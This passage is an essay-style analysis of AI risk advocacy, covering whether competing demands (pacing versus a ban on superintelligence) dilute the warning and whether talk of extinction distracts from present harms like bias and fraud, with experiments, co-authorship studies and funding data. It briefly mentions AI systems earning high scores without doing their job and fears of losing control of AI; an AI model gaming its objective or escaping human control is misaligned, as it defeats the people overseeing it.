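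Campaigners' organisations and public awareness grew together, but progress in AI could have caused both. By McAleese's estimate, the staff working on matters such as policy and communication grew fivefold between 2022 and 2025, while unprompted awareness more than tripled. ChatGPT gave donors a reason to fund new groups and everyone else a reason to think about AI. Public worry can also help the groups grow, because worried people join and donate.

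The same figures don't refute dilution, which is a claim about how the public would have reacted to fewer or more consistent voices. The 34 per cent awareness reached by August 2026 would be a disappointment if a handful of groups making one plain demand would have raised it to 50 per cent, but a success if it would otherwise have stopped at 15 per cent.

An experiment could test part of this by randomly assigning people to hear a warning three times from one speaker, once each from three speakers who agree, or once each from three who agree about the danger but want different remedies. If three speakers who agreed worried people more than one speaker did, that would be evidence of reinforcement. If people were less worried, or less willing to sign a petition, when the speakers wanted different remedies, that would be evidence of dilution.

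### Pacing development or banning superintelligence

In 2026, people who all feared losing control of AI disagreed over whether to ask for slower development or a ban on superintelligence. All three forms of dilution could have affected their message, but their effects differed greatly.

*Pacing the Frontier* clearly softened the warning, since at least one signatory was open to much stronger measures than the public could have guessed from the letter. But the mild wording had a benefit, because it allowed employees who oppose a ban to sign.

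The employees and the campaigners for a ban largely agree about the danger. Both fear that automated AI research could advance too fast for people to control. They disagree more about whether extra time would allow anyone to make a superintelligence safe. Someone who listened to both groups would still hear that people might lose control, though Soares had a point that a phrase like "emerging risks" could suggest only the recent hacks.

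Whether the two demands contradict each other depends on the time frame. Before deciding whether to ban superintelligence, a government could develop ways to check that companies are slowing down, and it would need similar methods to enforce a ban. The bill from Sanders and Casar contains both a pause and a permanent ban. FLI's prohibition would end if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public supported it, so it is closer to a very strict form of pacing than to the bill's permanent ban.

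The contradiction becomes unavoidable once somebody is ready to build a superintelligence, because some supporters of pacing would want to go ahead and campaigners such as Miotti would not.

Politicians can use the difference long before that. Burnham's government rejected the British lawmakers' request for a ban, and he later proposed milder guardrails. The demand for a ban may have made the guardrails easier to accept, which would be reinforcement, or the milder proposals may have given Burnham something respectable to offer instead of a ban, which would be dilution. Downing Street did not credit the campaigners for his concern, but that is weak evidence against their influence, because a government that had just refused their main demand had little reason to thank them.

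## Whether talk of extinction drew attention from present harms

Some critics think the public hears too much about the danger of losing control of AI. Many of them study AI systems already in use. They argue that attention is limited, so warnings about future machines draw it away from biased software, surveillance, fraud and lost work. This argument is nearly as old as the popular books on AI risk. Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who later co-founded the AI Now Institute, calling superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

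### The charge in its proponents' words

The 2023 letter calling for a pause cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the harm that large language models can do. All four strongly criticised the letter in a reply published on 31 March through DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru had founded. They agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

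Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The complaint was a little unfair, since the letter did mention propaganda and lost jobs. But the letter described them as things machines might do in the future, while the four critics were writing about people companies were already harming, such as workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering a system's output.

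In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues explained how talk of extinction would crowd out attention to present harms. The four researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, wrote in the magazine Noema that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose priorities. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to settle on one subject.

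They added that a law written for one danger may make another worse. Restricting the open release of AI models makes sense if the aim is to prevent a rogue superintelligence, but it could also make AI systems harder for outsiders to examine and help a few companies keep a monopoly.

Richards and his colleagues objected to making extinction from AI a global priority, though they did not want research on it to stop and granted that the subject draws politicians' attention to AI safety. They compared it to an asteroid strike, which could also end the human species but gets little money because it is so unlikely. Their argument therefore depends on how likely extinction is. If extinction from AI is about as unlikely as a large asteroid strike, almost any attention it takes from fraud or bias is wasted. But taking some attention from other problems may be justified if the chance is 5 per cent,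 the median estimate among AI researchers in 2023.

Popular books may be especially good at drawing attention away from present harms because they contain memorable stories. The paperclip story, for example, is easier to retell than an account of skewed training data. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* quotes an arts and humanities specialist who said that the "wonderful stories" in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

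Organisations that make this charge differ in how far they take it. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks are serious and objects only to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence receives. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) goes further, arguing that stories of catastrophe hide strained electricity grids, water shortages and exploited labour, and give industry insiders more authority than voters. It also describes strikes, copyright lawsuits and campaigns against data centres as a direct response to those harms. American communities voted to restrict data centres in November 2026, when extinction was in the headlines, so talk of extinction had evidently not hidden the harms from them.

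### How AI ethics and AI safety grew apart

Researchers usually call the study of harm from present systems AI ethics, and the study of how to control advanced ones AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the two fields to different origins. AI safety began with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and others, turned their worry into engineering problems, such as how to stop a system from earning a high score without doing its job. AI ethics grew out of applied ethics and the social study of technology, and its researchers ask who gains and who loses when an institution uses a system.

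If a bank's software turns down too many women for loans, a safety researcher might say that the bank gave the software a badly specified objective. An ethics researcher might point to decades of unequal lending in the data and ask whose interests the objective served. Ethics researchers also say that safety researchers distract people, while engineers say that demands for "justice" are too vague to build into a model.

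In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) reports that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected the two camps to accuse each other equally of taking attention. He says his own sympathies lie mostly with AI safety. The same imbalance would be expected if AI safety were in fact taking attention from AI ethics, since researchers who are gaining attention have little reason to complain.

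Häggström suggests that some ethicists dismiss the risk because a disaster that kills everyone doesn't fit their picture of a struggle between privileged and marginalised groups. He admits that this is the most speculative part of his essay. His explanation is less persuasive because some critics do give reasons for thinking extinction unlikely. Richards and his colleagues spent much of their essay doing so, arguing, for example, that AI systems depend on people for electricity and chips.

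Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the division between safety and ethics researchers. They collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keywords, and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same camp. After following five co-authorship links, they could connect only 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with an expected 21.5 per cent in a network with the same links but randomly assigned labels.

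They also conclude that contact between the camps depends dangerously on a few well-connected people, because the top 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between them. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of the concentration would appear however one divided the researchers. The two groups seldom write together, but many members apparently know something about each other's subject, since 51 per cent of the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.

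### Attempts to join them

Several people tried to settle the dispute before it became fierce. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed a reconciliation based on their shared interest in AI. A year later, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then director of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, called the division a mistake and gave each side a practical reason to read the other's work. They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about policies and collaborations that begin with today's problems, because these may shape what happens later. People working on privacy or bias, they added, could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans.

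*Bridging the gap* borrowed an idea from law, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same measure without agreeing on the reason. For instance, a privacy campaigner and someone who fears extinction could both back compulsory inspections of AI companies. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that the two concerns are linked, because present harms can make other threats to human survival worse. If so, some work on present harms also reduces existential risk.

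Häggström proposes an alliance between the two camps against a third, the accelerationists, who fear that regulation will slow AI's benefits. He cites Scott Alexander's argument that until companies learn how to control their systems, neither the people who want less racist AI nor those who fear being killed by it will get what they want. He also advises safety researchers to talk less about people living millions of years from now, since readers themselves may be in danger.

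Some ethicists reject such an alliance. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that AI safety and accelerationism belong to the same family of futurist movements, and Torres expects many safety researchers to join the race to superintelligence once they think they can control it. Häggström thinks Gebru and Torres have made the quarrel worse, but concedes that the heads of the leading laboratories warn about extinction while racing ahead. Torres is right about some people in AI safety, since many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* hope for a safe superintelligence, but the prediction doesn't fit those who want a permanent ban.

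Judging by Roytburg and Miller's figures, the bridging papers of 2018 to 2022 had little visible effect on which researchers wrote papers together. The two researchers suggest more direct methods, such as conference tracks that accept only papers written jointly by technical researchers and social scientists.

### Headlines shown to 10,800 people

Alarm about one danger of AI may draw attention away from others, but Häggström points out that it could instead make people pay more attention to AI in general, and some of that attention could go to the other dangers. Suppose a country's politicians spend 100 hours a year on AI, 30 on the risk of losing control of it and 70 on present harms. If the total is fixed and they spend 20 more hours on loss of control, present harms lose 20. But if public alarm doubles the total to 200 hours, split equally, present harms gain 30 hours, although their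 share falls from 70 to 50 per cent.

Two political scientists in Zurich, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, tested whether talk of extinction draws people's attention away from present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

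Each participant in three of the groups read five headlines with a few lines of text. One group read about AI as a catastrophic risk, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be, though not every experiment included all three ratings.

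Readers of the catastrophe headlines rated AI as more capable of causing catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

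| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control group | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
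| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven differences are positive, including the only one that is clearly more than chance. The seventh, a fall in May, just missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. After reading about extinction, the May participants thought that bias or misinformation would matter somewhat less if it occurred, as the critics had predicted.

The fall did not recur in June. Based on its unadjusted P value, the June result is compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points, half the size of May's. But the June participants were all American, so the experiment can't show whether British readers react differently.

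Participants in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and that immediate harms were more likely. Reading five headlines about extinction did not change that order. Häggström reports that in an earlier experiment, by Friedrich in 2023, people who had first read about AI safety gave more support to dealing with problems in AI ethics.

Readers on each side could easily overstate these results. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, says that Hoes checked the claim of distraction and that it "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones. Her version is closer to the evidence, because the participants read a few headlines once and answered soon afterwards, whereas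 the critics are worried about years of coverage.

### Five kinds of evidence from 2023

In late 2023 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum looked for real-world evidence that talk of extinction had drawn attention from present harms. The pause letter, Hinton's resignation from Google and the statement on extinction had all come that spring, so any loss of attention should have followed. The writer, who works on AI governance, acknowledged being closer to the safety camp and considered each kind of evidence weak by itself.

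In October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. Joy Buolamwini, a leading critic of biased software, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and electoral interference, but introducing a bill takes little of a legislature's time, and most bills never become law. The British summit at Bletchley Park also suggests that talk of extinction drew attention from present harms, since three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments could handle bias and misinformation better.

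Google searches for most ethics researchers and organisations held steady or rose after the spring. The writer then estimated how interest in extinction affected interest in each subject. Most effects were close to zero, though searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, rose and searches for copyright fell. The writer assumed that only general interest in AI affects both kinds of search, but conceded that this is false. A lawsuit in the news could easily affect both. People also search for copyright for many reasons unconnected with AI.

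Prominent ethics researchers gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring than before. They included Meredith Whittaker, who had called the extinction warning a "ghost story", and Bender. But the new followers may have followed them because of the dispute over extinction, in which case the increase shows interest in the critics but is little evidence of interest in biased software.

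Ethics groups did not lose their funding either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, which raised its annual support for the group from about $110,000 under a 2021 grant to about $440,000. The foundation's annual support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. However, foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings. A few successful organisations also can't represent the whole field.

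The last kind of evidence was a comparison with environmentalism. People seldom accuse climate campaigners of distracting the public from air pollution, although it contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. The writer wasn't convinced, because most people who worry about present environmental damage also accept the warnings about climate change and so have less reason to resent those warnings. Deaths from air pollution have fallen in richer countries as concern about the climate has grown, but they might have fallen faster without that concern.

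ChatGPT and GPT-4 also complicate the first four kinds of evidence, because they raised interest in nearly everything about AI that year. Attention to present harms could have grown, but less than it would have without the warnings. Still, the evidence makes a severe and immediate loss of attention unlikely.

The writer concluded that the whole debate distracts from the question of how large the risks are. This is partly right, since someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy will resent even one hearing about it. But someone who takes both extinction and present harms seriously still needs to know whether discussing one hinders work on the other.

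### Newspapers, grants and laws

People can become more worried about extinction without worrying less about fraud, and participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could rate both highly. But space on a newspaper's front page and time in a parliament's schedule are limited. If a committee has time for only one hearing on AI before the summer, its members have to choose between voice-cloning fraud and superintelligence, even if they all worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open the effects on funding and regulators' attention.

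The available evidence on newspapers doesn't suggest that extinction has dominated their coverage of AI risk. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that reporters emphasize tangible harms, such as misinformation, misuse and damage to the economy or the environment, more than researchers do. The study predates the headlines of 2026, and it can't show what reporters would have covered if nobody had mentioned extinction.

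American state legislators had also paid little attention to extinction. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by state committees on AI with research papers. Forty-four per cent of the committee reports discussed misinformation. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals or coming into conflict with human ones, compared with 48 per cent of the papers. There was no sign that talk of extinction had crowded out other issues in those committees. Congress may be different, especially since September 2026, when members of both parties rushed to propose laws on superintelligence.

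In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assessed the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by raising investment in AI, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, helping companies keep attention on the future, and leading politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

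They found little support for any of the four. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and executives were already powerful. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what one would expect if talk of extinction drew attention from present harms. They accepted that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data might help with present harms but do nothing to prevent extinction.

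One of the philosophers' co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The paper also takes some of its evidence from the Effective Altruism Forum study, so its conclusion isn't fully independent of that study. The paper shows that the critics haven't proved their case about institutions, but not that the critics are wrong.

The effect of grants is the hardest to judge, because nobody knows where the money would have gone otherwise. If Open Philanthropy had not taken up AI risk, it might well have spent the money on pandemics or malaria, in which case research on biased software would have lost little. Some money raised to prevent extinction has also been spent on publicising more immediate concerns, as with FLI's advertisements about children and work.

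An experiment with editors could test crowding out more directly. A researcher could ask each editor to fill a page with six stories from a list of twelve, including one on AI fraud and one on AI surveillance. Half the editors' lists would also include a story about extinction. It would be crowding out if those editors made room for it by dropping the fraud or surveillance story, rather than a story on an unrelated subject such as football.

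Merve Hickok thinks that money going to the opposing camps has polarised the field, according to an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. She thinks this undermines policymakers' response at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. She criticises the industry's political committees as much as the donors who fear extinction. Nobody has measured the effect, but polarisation could draw attention from present harms even if legislators had unlimited time. For example, an official who thinks of AI safety as the other side's cause may reject a rule on biased hiring software because its supporters call it a safety measure.
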